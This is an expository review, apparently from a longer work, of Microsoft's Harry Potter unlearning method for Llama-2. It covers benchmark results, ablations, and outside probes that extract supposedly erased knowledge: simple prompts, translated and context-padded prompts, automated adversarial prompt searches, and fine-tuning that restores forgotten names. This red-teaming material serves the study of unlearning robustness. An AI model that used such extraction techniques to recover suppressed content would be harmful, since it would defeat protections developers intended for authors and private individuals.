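| Measure | Original model | 20 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
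| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

The last three rows show the share of correct answers on general benchmarks. ARC-challenge contains difficult school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande, it identifies which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The ARC-challenge score fell by 2.6 percentage points, the largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks the researchers used. None of the seven focuses on other fantasy novels or British folklore, where one would expect the most damage.

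The completion score reached 0.007 after 80 steps and stayed there through step 120, while the benchmark scores continued to slip. The released model was trained for all 120 steps, but the benchmark results in Microsoft's model card match those for 80. The differences between the two sets of results are too small to matter much.

The completions show the change better than the averages do. The fine-tuned model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with a talking cat and a dragon. In another completion, Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball. When Harry looked into an ornate mirror in a disused classroom, the original model correctly wrote that he saw his parents, while the fine-tuned model wrote that he saw his own soul.

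Eldan and Russinovich also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that their company had trained only on synthetic text. They trained it further on the novels, then used the method to unlearn them. They say only that the results were qualitatively very similar to those for Llama-2. The original Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on the novels, could have served as a substitute for the retrained model that was too expensive to make for Llama-2. Comparing the original with the unlearned version would have come much closer to the formal definition of unlearning than any list of prompts can.

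### Each half of the method alone

The researchers then removed one component at a time (ablation). With the reinforced model and no dictionary, the completion score never dropped by more than "a factor of 0.3" under any settings they tried, so presumably at least 70% of the Familiarity remained. This version did not work at all on basic prompts such as the one about Harry Potter's best friends.

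The dictionary without the reinforced model did much better. By searching the training settings, the researchers found a version that matched the full method's Familiarity score, but the training lowered its benchmark scores more. Its WinoGrande score fell to 0.61, compared with 0.657 for the full method after 120 steps. HellaSwag fell to 0.54 instead of 0.557, and ARC-challenge to 0.40 instead of 0.414.

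The list of names accounts for most of the forgetting, at least as this score measures it, and the reinforced model makes the forgetting more efficient. Gaps in the list are therefore a concern. The worked example with "The Boy Who Lived" suggests that the reinforced model might close some of them, but the ablation doesn't show whether it does, because the researchers compared only average scores. GPT-4 had rated the subtlety of every prompt, so they could have reported obvious names and subtle descriptions separately, but they published no such breakdown for any version of the model.

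### The leaks

Eldan and Russinovich found no trace of the books in the vast majority of responses, but they found a few leaks and printed two. In one, the fine-tuned model listed Hogwarts first when asked for the names of famous fictional schools, but wrongly attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. In the other, both the original and the fine-tuned model correctly answered "Mudblood" when asked for the wizarding world's insult for people whose parents have no magic.

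The researchers describe all the leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge that someone could have without reading the books. They suspect it came from material outside the novels, such as text about merchandise or the theme park, which their unlearning data did not cover. They couldn't check because they didn't have Llama-2's training data.

This explanation is at best incomplete, because the fine-tuning text contained both words. "Hogwarts" occurs throughout the novels and had its own entry in the dictionary, and "Mudblood" comes from the characters' dialogue. But the text probably lacked the contexts in which the words leaked. The method changes predictions in contexts like those in its training examples, and the novels are unlikely to include a list of famous fictional schools.

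Neither prompt contains the name of a character or place from the books. This would be expected if the forgetting depended on listed names, but two leaks are very little evidence, and other prompts without such names count against that explanation. Given the prompt about the wizard stranded in London, the fine-tuned model did not mention the Knight Bus. In another prompt, a boy's forehead scar begins to burn on his way to the great hall, and the fine-tuned model wrote "the castle" where the original model had written "Hogwarts". The researchers quote the prompt about the boy in the cupboard but not the model's answer.

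Wikipedia-level knowledge may not matter if the aim is to protect an author's wording. Russinovich and Salem (2025) later worked on that narrower problem in *Obliviate*, where they try to stop a model from reproducing passages word for word while still letting it answer questions about Harry Potter.

### Stated limits and the public release

Eldan and Russinovich concede that the Potter books may have been an easy target for their method. The novels are full of invented words, and GPT-4, which helped build the dictionary, already had knowledge of them. Non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms and often conveys ideas or cultural perspectives. They did not know whether their method could remove those. They also warn that tests based on prompts could miss knowledge that a more determined tester would find.

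Eldan and Russinovich put the WHP model online for anyone to download so that other people could test the unlearning. They compare this testing to jailbreaking, in which users search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions. In their blog post, they asked readers to try to recover the erased knowledge and report what they found. Microsoft warns in the model card that users will probably come across a few minor leaks.

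The code was harder to get than the model. When a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked for the code and the evaluation prompts, one of the two researchers replied that they had not yet managed to publish the code but would send it by email. Outsiders could test the model themselves, but had to write to the researchers if they wanted to repeat the training. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reported that prompts naming neither the series nor its hero could still make the model produce terms from the books.

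## Ten prompts from an outside tester in 2024

Early in 2024 Adam Shostack, a computer security specialist at the University of Washington, downloaded the WHP model and asked it about muggles and evil wizards. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) argues that the claim in Eldan and Russinovich's abstract that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content" is too broad. His evidence was ten prompts and the model's answers to them.

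He ran the model on a 2019 iMac using Ollama, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. He converted the model to Ollama's file format and left every setting at its default. Ollama's users have to name the model they want to start, so he thought it unlikely that he had tested the wrong one.

Shostack wanted to know how the fine-tuning had dealt with phrases closely tied to Harry Potter. Some of his prompts used what he called archetypes, ideas that people can word in many ways, such as a boy who lives under the stairs. Others used "muggle" and "mudblood", terms that the two researchers might have missed. He also tried "he who shall not be named", a phrase for the villain Voldemort, which he thought they probably couldn't eliminate. At that point he had read only their blog post, which mentions swapping unique phrases for generic ones but doesn't explain how they compiled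 the list.

### The answers

The table lists shortened versions of the prompts in Shostack's order. He labelled an answer explicit if it clearly mentioned Harry Potter and implicit if it came close.

| | Prompt | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A story about a boy who lived under the stairs | Timmy finds a tunnel under the stairs and plays there | |
| 2 | The boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard | No output | |
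| 3 | The same again | Jack, aged 10, meets a dark magic user on a camping trip | |
| 4 | What a mudblood is | A rare creature with the power of light and dark magic | |
| 5 | What a muggle is, without making anything up | Ask a friend who likes the "harry harris series by jasper fforde" | Implicit |
| 6 | The same again | A non-magical person in the Harry Potter books "by Terry Pratchett" | Explicit |
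| 7 | What the model knows about "he who shall not be named" | "Voldemar Grunther", from the video game series *The Elder Scrolls* | Implicit |
| 8 | Nearly the same again | The villain of the Harry Potter series "by Michael Scott", then figures from seven other works | Explicit |
| 9 | What a mudblood is | A player below level 50 in the video game *Final Fantasy XIV* | |
| 10 | A concise definition of mudblood, with the most popular use of the slur | An insult for people of supposedly impure ancestry | |

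The archetypes produced nothing that clearly came from the novels. In *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack says they were too generic and that the model did fairly well on his first attempts. He discarded the last answer because the word "slur" in the prompt and the "blood" in "mudblood" could have led to it without knowledge of the books.

"Voldemar" is the more convincing of the two near misses. Changing one letter and adding another turns it into "Voldemort", and Shostack found no Voldemar Grunther on Google or Bing. It would be a strange coincidence for a model to invent that name in reply to that phrase. "Harry Harris" is weaker evidence because Harry is a common name, but it resembles the "Harry Hex" series in one of the leaks that Eldan and Russinovich themselves reported. Jasper Fforde is a real fantasy novelist, although Shostack at first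 took him for another invention.

The eighth answer reveals less than its label suggests. It describes Voldemort as a powerful and shadowy figure who seeks ultimate power over the world, then describes four of the seven other figures in almost the same words. The model had evidently kept some connection between the phrase and the title "Harry Potter", but the answer contains no sign that the model remembered anything else about Voldemort.

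Shostack added two more prompts after a reader, Kris Yun, pointed out that Harry is "the boy who lived", not "the boy who survived". When he asked for a story about the boy who lived, the model continued the phrase with "in the cupboard" at first and "in the wall" on another attempt. The cupboard matches the novels, but "the boy who lived" also reads like an unfinished phrase that needs a place. Shostack couldn't decide whether either answer counted.

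Loren Kohnfelder suggested the other late prompt, which drew the clearest answer. Shostack told the model about a news article in which a British man named Harry Potter complained that his name had made his life ridiculous, and asked what the problem was. The model answered that the man shared his name with one of the most famous fictional characters in the world, "The Boy Who Lived", from J.K. Rowling's series. A model without knowledge of the books might have inferred that the man had a famous namesake, but it could hardly have produced the epithet and the author's name. Shostack left this answer out of his count because it came after the first ten.

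### What counts as recall

The sixth answer has the right series and the right meaning of "muggle", but the wrong author. It also adds a second meaning, a clumsy person, which is unrelated to the novels. Under Eldan and Russinovich's grading instructions it would still get the top grade, because it contains a name unique to the books that was not in the prompt, and the instructions don't take marks off for errors.

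To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, wrote stricter instructions because they found that the original ones flagged too much. When they tried the originals with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 questions and answers, only about 28% of its flags were correct. Their own rules count only proper nouns specific to the series, and one version rejects any misspelling, such as "Dumbledor". Under that version, "Voldemar" and "Harry Harris" score nothing. The muggle answer scores for the words "Harry Potter", but gets no credit for defining "muggle" correctly and no penalty for Pratchett.

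These rules also give little weight to whether an answer is correct. One of To and Le's worked examples has a prompt about the things someone had to find and eliminate to destroy "him". The sample answer lists the Forbidden Forest, which is a place in the novels but not one of those things, and a Cursed Mountain, which is invented. "Forbidden Forest" still counts as a reference, as do the series title and Rowling's name.

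Eldan and Russinovich set out to break associations, and counting names is a reasonable way to measure whether an association survives. The model still connected "muggle" with "Harry Potter", whichever author it named, so the answer is a failure by their standard. This failure would matter less for copyright, since the answer contains none of Rowling's prose.

The method itself may have produced the correct definition, though this would not explain the title. Many generic translations keep the meaning of the term they replace, as when "Apparition" becomes "Teleportation". If "muggle" was in the dictionary, its translation may well have been something like "ordinary person" or "non-magical person". The labels would then have come from text about such people, and training on them would have taught the model to keep using "muggle" in roughly its original sense.

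The answers about "mudblood" suggest that the link between a word and its meaning can survive in only one direction. Eldan and Russinovich had described the insult and got the word "Mudblood" back. Shostack supplied the word and asked for its meaning, and the model made up a magical creature and then a rule from a video game. Two answers are too few to establish a pattern, but testing in only one direction could miss knowledge that survives in the other.

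Shostack asked GPT-4 to act like a model trained to forget Harry Potter. It replied that it couldn't provide information about "He Who Shall Not Be Named" as it related to the Harry Potter series, so the refusal itself revealed the connection. He then told it not to refer to its training or to the books and films, and it replied that the phrase could refer to various people.

### Why the count is not a leakage rate

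Shostack found at least two clear counterexamples to complete erasure, and one is enough to refute such a claim. It is less certain that anyone had made it. The abstract comes close, but both the paper and Microsoft's model card allow for a few leaks. Shostack's more useful finding is that a leak took very little effort to produce. The model first mentioned Harry Potter while he was running warm-up prompts to check that Ollama worked.

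Two explicit answers out of ten give only a rough estimate of the leakage rate, 20%. If the prompts had been a random sample of everything a user might ask, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 56%. At a true rate of 56%, only about one in 40 sets of ten prompts would produce two or fewer explicit answers. The real uncertainty is greater, because Shostack picked prompts that he hoped would cause leaks, and the ten prompts cover only five subjects, with three prompts about mudbloods.

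The model also gave different answers to the same question. The two muggle prompts differ only by a full stop, yet one answer named Harry Potter and the other advised asking a friend. Ollama's default settings evidently make token choice partly random, so each answer is only one of many possible answers. If a prompt brings out the name 20% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A proper test would run each prompt many times and report how often the model leaked.

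The most serious gap is that the test doesn't include the original Llama-2 for comparison. That model might also have responded to the first prompt with a story about a boy called Timmy, because the prompt mentions neither magic nor cruel relatives. If so, the answer would not be evidence of forgetting. A comparison would also show whether the original model knew that Rowling, not Pratchett, invented muggles, and so whether fine-tuning had damaged that knowledge. Lynch and colleagues did run the original model alongside the WHP model in their larger set of tests.

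Shostack presented his work as a lightweight experiment and published all the prompts and answers, including those that didn't support his conclusion. He also recognised that the harder problem was defining a successful test, especially for a real person whom a prompt can describe without naming.

### Whether "muggle" was on the list

The dictionary would show whether "muggle" was an anchor term, but no public copy has turned up. Eldan and Russinovich print only 11 of the roughly 1,500 entries, and "muggle" is not one of them. A footnote in their paper refers to a GitHub repository without giving a link. In February 2025 the model's download page, Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter*, had the parameters, tokenizer, settings, licence and readme file, but no dictionary, training code or test prompts. An online catalogue lists the training data as *Harry Potter unlearning dataset* (Eldan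 and Russinovich, 2024), but gives the same download page as its homepage.

Liu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They reported in 2024 that the code was not available, so they rebuilt the method from their own understanding. Eldan or Russinovich may have shared the dictionary privately, as Eldan did with the evaluation prompts. Anyone could make a new list by giving the novels to a current model, but it wouldn't show what was on the old one.

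After reading the paper, Shostack thought "muggle" was probably among the listed terms. He was glad he hadn't read it earlier, because he would have taken this for granted and probably not run the same experiments. His guess is sensible, since the word appears throughout the novels and GPT-4 picked out much rarer terms, such as the potion Felix Felicis.

If the word was missing, its link to the books could have survived, as the link from "The Boy Who Lived" did in the earlier worked example. The researchers could easily fix this by adding the word and training again.

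If "muggle" was listed, the training acted on it directly but did not affect every use of it. The novels use the word in narrative and dialogue, while Shostack asked for a definition. In one of Eldan and Russinovich's narrative prompts, the pictures in a newspaper are unlike those in "any muggle newspaper because they were", and the model has to supply the next word. The original model gave "moving" a probability of 46%, and 120 steps of fine-tuning reduced this to under 2%. The same model could still define "muggle" when Shostack asked. A longer list would not prevent this kind of leak, though a wider range of training text might.

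The word could also have been on the list in only one form. The algorithm matches tokens exactly, and "Muggle" is capitalized in the novels, but Shostack typed it in lowercase. Training on one form may well carry over to the other, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

Two of the other prompts are easier to classify because they misquote the novels. One was "He who shall not be named". The phrase in the novels, as To and Le give it, is "He-Who-Must-Not-Be-Named". GPT-4 compiled the dictionary from passages of the novels, so Shostack's version was almost certainly not an entry, but the model still produced "Voldemar" once and "Harry Potter" once in response. The other misquotation, "the boy who survived", was presumably also unlisted, and it produced only Jack and his camping trip.

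The prompt about a man named Harry Potter is the opposite case. "Harry" was on the list, yet the model still produced the epithet, the author and the character's fame. The training text probably contained few news stories about real people named Harry Potter, and adding to the list would not have changed that.

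## Eight tests by outside researchers, and later probes

Shostack's test of ten prompts did not show how the original Llama-2 would have answered them. In February 2024, Lynch and colleagues compared the original with the WHP model in eight tests. Of the 17 earlier works on unlearning in language models that they had surveyed, none had translated its test prompts into another language, and only one had checked whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

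| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the WHP model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original's |
| Altered prompts | Added wording to encourage recall | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Added context | Put a summary or the opening of the first novel before the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the novels | After 8,000, Familiarity came close to the untouched original's |
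| Trivia | Asked questions about the series | Better than the original on short answers, a little worse on two-way choices |
| Hidden states | Trained probes to pick out correct answers | The probes did about as well as on the original |
| Prompting baseline | Told the original to act as if it knew nothing of the series | The WHP model still had the lower Familiarity |
| Related topics | Measured Familiarity with five neighbouring subjects | It fell in four of the five |

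None of these tests separates references on the replacement list from references missing from it. The Familiarity prompts mix the names of main characters with hints such as a forehead scar, and the results are averages over all the prompts. The Russian prompts come closest to testing unlisted references, because "Harry" and "Hogwarts" are written in Cyrillic letters in Russian, which the list would not match. The trivia questions mention Harry Potter by name, so they can show that knowledge survived but not that a gap in the list was responsible.

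### A smaller fall in Familiarity

Lynch and colleagues measured a Familiarity of 0.09 for the WHP model, 77% below the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a drop of nearly 98%, from 0.290 to 0.007. Different scoring weights can't explain the gap between the two percentages, because both teams counted an explicit detail five times as heavily as a thematic one, and neither can a different scale, which would cancel out in a percentage.

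The most likely cause is the grading. Lynch and colleagues calculated their scores directly from GPT-4's grades, while Eldan and Russinovich inspected their final completions by hand because they had found GPT-4's grading inaccurate. If a grader counts references that aren't there, both models' scores rise by a similar amount, which is a much larger proportional change for a score near zero.

The numbers fit this explanation quite well. If 0.09 is 77% below the original model's score, the original scored about 0.39. Subtracting 0.083 from both scores gives 0.31 and 0.007, close to the figures Eldan and Russinovich published. This works only if their scale ran from 0 to 1, which their paper leaves unclear. But if it ran from 0 to 5, their 0.290 would be just 0.058 on the scale Lynch and colleagues used, far below the 0.39 calculated above for the same model.

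To and Le provide further support. They applied the method to Llama-2-7B themselves and graded the completions under their stricter rules. For 32.7% of the prompts, the original model produced at least one reference that counted, while the unlearned model produced none for any prompt. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap. For example, Lynch and colleagues cut each completion off after 20 tokens, and Eldan and Russinovich don't report their completion length.

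### Other languages, altered prompts and added context

Both models scored far lower in Spanish and Russian than in English, and the WHP model still scored below the original. Lynch and colleagues took this as a sign that the forgetting had carried over to other languages, but conceded that Llama-2 did too poorly in those languages for a firm conclusion.

All five later worked on a larger study that repeated several of the tests, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers on that study appear to have trained their own version of the WHP model, since they report an average over several training runs. They describe the method as fine-tuning on a generic version of the books and do not mention a reinforced model, so theirs may be one of the partial versions. The table gives their model's Familiarity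 scores.

| Prompts | Original Llama-2 | Unlearned version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, unaltered | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |
| In Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 94% |
| Altered to encourage recall | 0.463 | 0.059 | 87% |
| With a summary of the series | 0.575 | 0.071 | 88% |
| With text from the novels | 0.705 | 0.037 | 95% |

This time the original model scored higher in Spanish than in English, so poor Spanish can't explain the low score after unlearning. The forgetting did carry over to Spanish, but a Spanish prompt still contains "Harry" and "Hogwarts", so the result provides little evidence about references that avoid the listed names.

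The altered prompts had only a small effect in both studies. In the later study, they lowered the original model's score and raised the unlearned model's score from 0.044 to 0.059.

The effect of added context is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues used two summaries written by GPT-4 and the first few lines of the first novel, all of which raised the WHP model's Familiarity. They tried to keep answers to the test prompts out of the summaries. But both summaries name Ron and Hermione as Harry's friends, and one of Eldan and Russinovich's sample prompts breaks off just before naming his best friends, so a model could complete it by copying from the summary. The grading instructions exclude references already in the prompt, but it is unclear from the paper whether the grader treated the summary as part of the prompt.

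Text from the novels raised the WHP model's score in the first study but slightly lowered the unlearned model's score in the second. The second result is closer to what the method should produce, because the fine-tuning replaced the model's predictions in this kind of passage.

### The prompting baseline and neighbouring subjects

Fine-tuning is worth the trouble only if it does more than a simple instruction. Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama-2 to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Its Familiarity score dropped but stayed above the WHP model's. The same instruction barely changed the WHP model's score. Thaker and colleagues had found much the same with their own instruction.

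The fine-tuning also weakened the model's knowledge of some related subjects, which the seven general benchmarks had not shown. Lynch and colleagues wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five subjects: English mythology, the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. They adapted the Familiarity grading to measure knowledge of each subject instead of the novels. Scores fell in four of the five, and they described the losses in English mythology and the films as significant.

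The loss of film knowledge might count as a success, because Microsoft wanted the released model to forget almost everything about the series, which includes the films. The loss of knowledge about English mythology is different, because Rowling borrowed from it and a model retrained without her books would still have learned about it. The labels probably caused this damage, since they steer the model away from any word that extra training on the novels makes more likely, and many of those words also appear in older stories about magic. With about 50 prompts per subject, though, small differences could be due to chance.

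### Why the trivia results differ

For the trivia test, GPT-4 expanded a sample of questions into a set of 1,239. They cover details such as the name of Harry's owl and who teaches Potions when he first arrives at Hogwarts. In the short-answer version, each model had to reply in one sentence, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply was correct. The WHP model did slightly better than the original model.

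In the other version, the model chose between two answers by giving a letter. Easy wrong answers came from outside the series, such as Garfield for the owl's name, and hard ones came from within it, such as Errol, another owl in the novels. Here the WHP model scored only slightly below the original.

Unlearning shouldn't add knowledge, so the small advantage on short answers is probably noise or an effect of how the model words its replies. More importantly, the model still answered the questions about as well as before, even though its Familiarity had fallen by 77%.

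Lynch and colleagues suspect that Familiarity favours this method because completions score higher for using the terms that the fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid. In one of their prompts, Ron and Hermione are practising spells and Ron accidentally causes something. The original model continued with Hermione shrinking, and the WHP model with a portal opening in the living room. The WHP model's continuation contains nothing from the novels, but that doesn't show that the model has forgotten who Hermione is. A model can continue a story without using what it knows about the characters, but it needs that knowledge to correctly answer a question such as what Harry's owl is called.

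The training and the test also both depended on GPT-4, which picked out the distinctive terms for the dictionary, wrote the test prompts and graded the completions. A fact that GPT-4 didn't recognise as peculiar to the novels could therefore be missing from both the dictionary and the score. The overlap is only partial, because GPT-4 graded without the dictionary and could flag a term that was missing from it. It could also flag a telling detail in ordinary words, though such a detail is easier to overlook than "Dumbledore".

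Avoiding vocabulary explains the two-way choices well, since "A" and "B" are not Harry Potter terms. It doesn't explain the correct short answers, which required words the fine-tuning discourages, like "Hedwig" and "Severus Snape". Lynch and colleagues' other explanation is that the fine-tuning changed how the model continued text, while the questions required it to answer. This explanation covers both versions.

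This is consistent with the training data, which was running text. The trivia prompts instead used Llama-2's chat format, an instruction followed by a question. Shostack got a definition of "muggle" by asking for one, which fits the same pattern.

A longer list of anchor terms would not have solved this problem. Every trivia question printed in the paper contains "Harry", "Hogwarts" or "Quidditch", which were all on the list, and the WHP model still answered correctly.

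### What the hidden states contained

Lynch and colleagues also used the same questions to test the model's internal activations. At each layer of both models, they trained a probe to tell from the hidden states which of two answers was correct. They trained some probes on questions with the correct answers marked. They trained others to find a pattern that was consistent across pairs of opposite answers, and used the marked answers only to decide which side of the pattern meant "correct".

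On easy questions, the probes trained with marked answers were as accurate for the WHP model as for the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, they did slightly worse for the WHP model but were still more accurate than the original's answers. The probes trained without marked answers were less reliable. Their accuracy varied widely between layers of the WHP model, and on hard questions it barely matched that of each model's own answers.

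Results on the easy questions may overstate how much knowledge remained. A probe can distinguish Hedwig from Garfield by detecting that one name goes with Harry Potter, or even that the other belongs to a comic strip, without any information about who owns which animal. Running the same probes on a model never trained on the series would show how accurate they can be with such clues alone, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

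The link between Hedwig and Harry Potter is still the kind that Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break, so its survival counts against their method. The hard questions are better evidence of detailed knowledge because both answers come from the novels. On these questions, the fine-tuning had a noticeable but small effect.

### Later searches for leaks

Two later studies used automated searches to find prompts that would make an unlearned model reveal more. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) tried to get such a model to reproduce 300 passages from the novels. They describe it as Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned Llama-2, presumably the WHP model, though they do not name the exact version.

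Their optimised prompts produced text that overlapped with the original passages by 23.6%, compared with 10.2% when the model was just asked to continue a passage. The measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Unrelated English passages score well above zero because they share common words such as "the" and "and".

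In a separate test of the same technique, Kassem and colleagues got 23.3% for books in a model's training data and 16.7% for books outside it. The unlearned model's result looks closer to the first figure. However, that test used other books, and the researchers do not report how the original Llama-2 performed on the Harry Potter passages. The search also had access to the passages, though it penalised prompts that repeated too much of them. The study therefore shows that plain continuation underestimates what the model can produce, but not how much of the novels the model retained after unlearning.

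To and Le applied the method to four models instead of using the released one. They then ran an automated search for text that, when added to each prompt, would lead the model to mention the series. The table shows the share of 251 prompts that produced at least one correct reference.

| Model | Original, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
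| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

The method worked best on Llama-2-7B, the model Eldan and Russinovich developed it for. On the 13-billion-parameter version and the newer Llama 3.1, a substantial share of ordinary prompts still produced references after unlearning. A good result on one small model from 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the method works on larger or later models.

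The last column is less conclusive because To and Le did not run the search on the original models. OPT-2.7B, an older model from Meta, produced no references before unlearning, yet the search drew references from the unlearned version on 13 of the 251 prompts. Perhaps OPT had always contained some knowledge that ordinary prompts failed to bring out. Running the search on the original model would have shown how many references the search produces without any unlearning.

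To and Le also needed a substitute for a model retrained without the novels and chose ICLM-7B, which had not been trained on them. They measured the gap between how each model and ICLM-7B processed the text of the books. Unlearning reduced the gap from 1.28 to 0.45 for OPT-2.7B but increased it from 0.77 to 1.29 for Llama-2-7B. ICLM-7B is a separate model with its own training, so part of any gap is unrelated to Harry Potter. Still, the Llama-2-7B result suggests that a model can stop producing references to the novels without becoming more like one that was never trained on them.

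The text that such a search finds is not a nickname or description that a person would think of. The leaks in the last column are evidence that the models retained associations with the series, but they don't show which unlisted references would bring those associations out.

### Bringing knowledge back by further training

Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the WHP model on short excerpts from the first three novels, using about 1% of the series in one run and 10% in another. Their fine-tuning method needed only one graphics processor. After the larger run, the WHP model's Familiarity was close to the original model's score before any extra training. The original model still scored higher when trained on the same excerpts.

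The model may have remembered the series, or it may have relearned it from the excerpts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that the first three novels directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one about Harry's friends. They designed their own experiments so that the new training text did not contain the answers.

One of these experiments tested recall of Rowling's exact wording. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on eight paragraphs from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorised them. They then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the paragraphs, and afterwards trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written without using any text from those paragraphs. Finally, they gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and compared its continuations with the originals.

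The average overlap was 0.84 after memorisation, 0.19 after unlearning and 0.78 after training on the facts. With four other unlearning methods, it recovered to between 0.44 and 0.72. The facts could not have supplied the missing wording, because when the researchers trained an ordinary Llama-2 that had not memorised the paragraphs on the same facts, its overlap stayed at 0.14.

This is strong evidence that those five methods suppressed the text without removing it. None of them replaces names, so the result does not test the "Who's Harry Potter" method. The model had also memorised the paragraphs only shortly before the unlearning, and wording learned in its original training might behave differently.

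The team's other Harry Potter experiment did use name replacement, again on a model of their own. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels, questions and answers, and fan discussions, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to the same material. Their ten test questions described Hermione without naming her. One was about a character who campaigns for house-elf rights, and another was about a student with bushy brown hair who excels in every subject.

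These descriptions are unlisted references that a user might type. When Hu and colleagues asked about the campaigner for house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", so the unlearning had affected a description as well as the name, at least in that example. The prompt was also a question, a format in which Lynch and colleagues had found that the WHP model answered well. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues included questions and answers in their unlearning data, while Eldan and Russinovich don't list any in theirs.

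The researchers then trained the model on one of the novels after deleting every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After 400 steps, it answered the question about house-elves with "Hermione Granger". It could not have learned her name from that text, so the name and its link to the description must have survived the unlearning. When the unlearning had been brief, more than 70% of attempts recovered the name. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. Longer retraining did not always help, and after 1,600 steps the model answered the same question with "Dolores Umbridge", another character.

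An ordinary chatbot user can't do this, because it requires training the model further. Anyone who downloads a model can, and so can customers of companies that offer fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues used an artificial example to study how a name can return in this way. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and made it unlearn some of the lists. They then retrained it on parts of those lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model still produced "Mark" again, and how often it did so depended on how many times the pair appeared in the original data.

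| Retraining | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| After 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| After 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The researchers think this happens because unlearning lowers the probability of each word in its context but leaves the associations between words in place. Once training restores one word, a strongly associated word can return with it. The experiment used lists of first names, which are much simpler than novels, and did not use name replacement. If real text behaves similarly, a famous epithet such as "The Boy Who Lived" would be more likely to bring back Harry Potter's name than a description that rarely appeared beside it.

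## A revised method for real people, and its test with nine aliases

Eldan and Russinovich had about 1,500 terms to replace. For a real person, the only term may be the person's name, and most of what a model knows about that person involves towns, dates and institutions that it should not forget. Liu and colleagues adapted name replacement to this situation and checked whether the forgetting still worked when a question used an alias.

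Liu and colleagues' main example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819 in Rantzau, in Holstein. A developer who has his Wikipedia page wants the model to forget Wattenbach but still answer correctly when asked where Rantzau is. They call this targeted unlearning, in which the model should lose a document's facts about the target and keep its facts about everything else. Name replacement suits the task because the developer chooses which names to change. If "Paul Marston" replaces "Wilhelm Wattenbach", the model has to guess Marston's birthplace. "Rantzau" stays in the text, so the training should not disturb the model's knowledge of the town.

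### The causal account

Eldan and Russinovich explained their method intuitively, as breaking the link between two entities. Liu and colleagues wanted to know what the predictions for the altered text estimate. In their model, *X* is the text so far, *Y* is what comes next, and *E* is the set of facts about the target.

The input "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" continues with "Rantzau". The facts of Wattenbach's life explain both the year in the input and the town that follows. In causal inference, a common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes the input *X* and the continuation *Y* correlated. But part of the connection doesn't depend on Wattenbach, since anyone who knows English expects a place name after "in the town of". Unlearning should keep this direct connection and remove the part that runs through *E*.

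To separate the two, Liu and colleagues imagine worlds in which Wattenbach's life went differently. In the real world *E* is (1819, Rantzau), while in another it might be (1923, New York). The prediction they want is an average over all these worlds:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation *do*(*X* = *x*) means that someone sets the input to *x* by hand, so the input carries no evidence about which world is the real one. Ordinary prediction differs only in the weights:

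$$p(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e \mid X=x)$$

Here each world's weight is proportional to how well it fits the input. A text with Wattenbach's name and birth year fits the real world, so that world gets nearly all the weight and the prediction is "Rantzau". In the first formula, the weights don't depend on the input. Liu and colleagues spread them evenly over the facts of everyone in the real population, so the true facts about Wattenbach get almost no weight.

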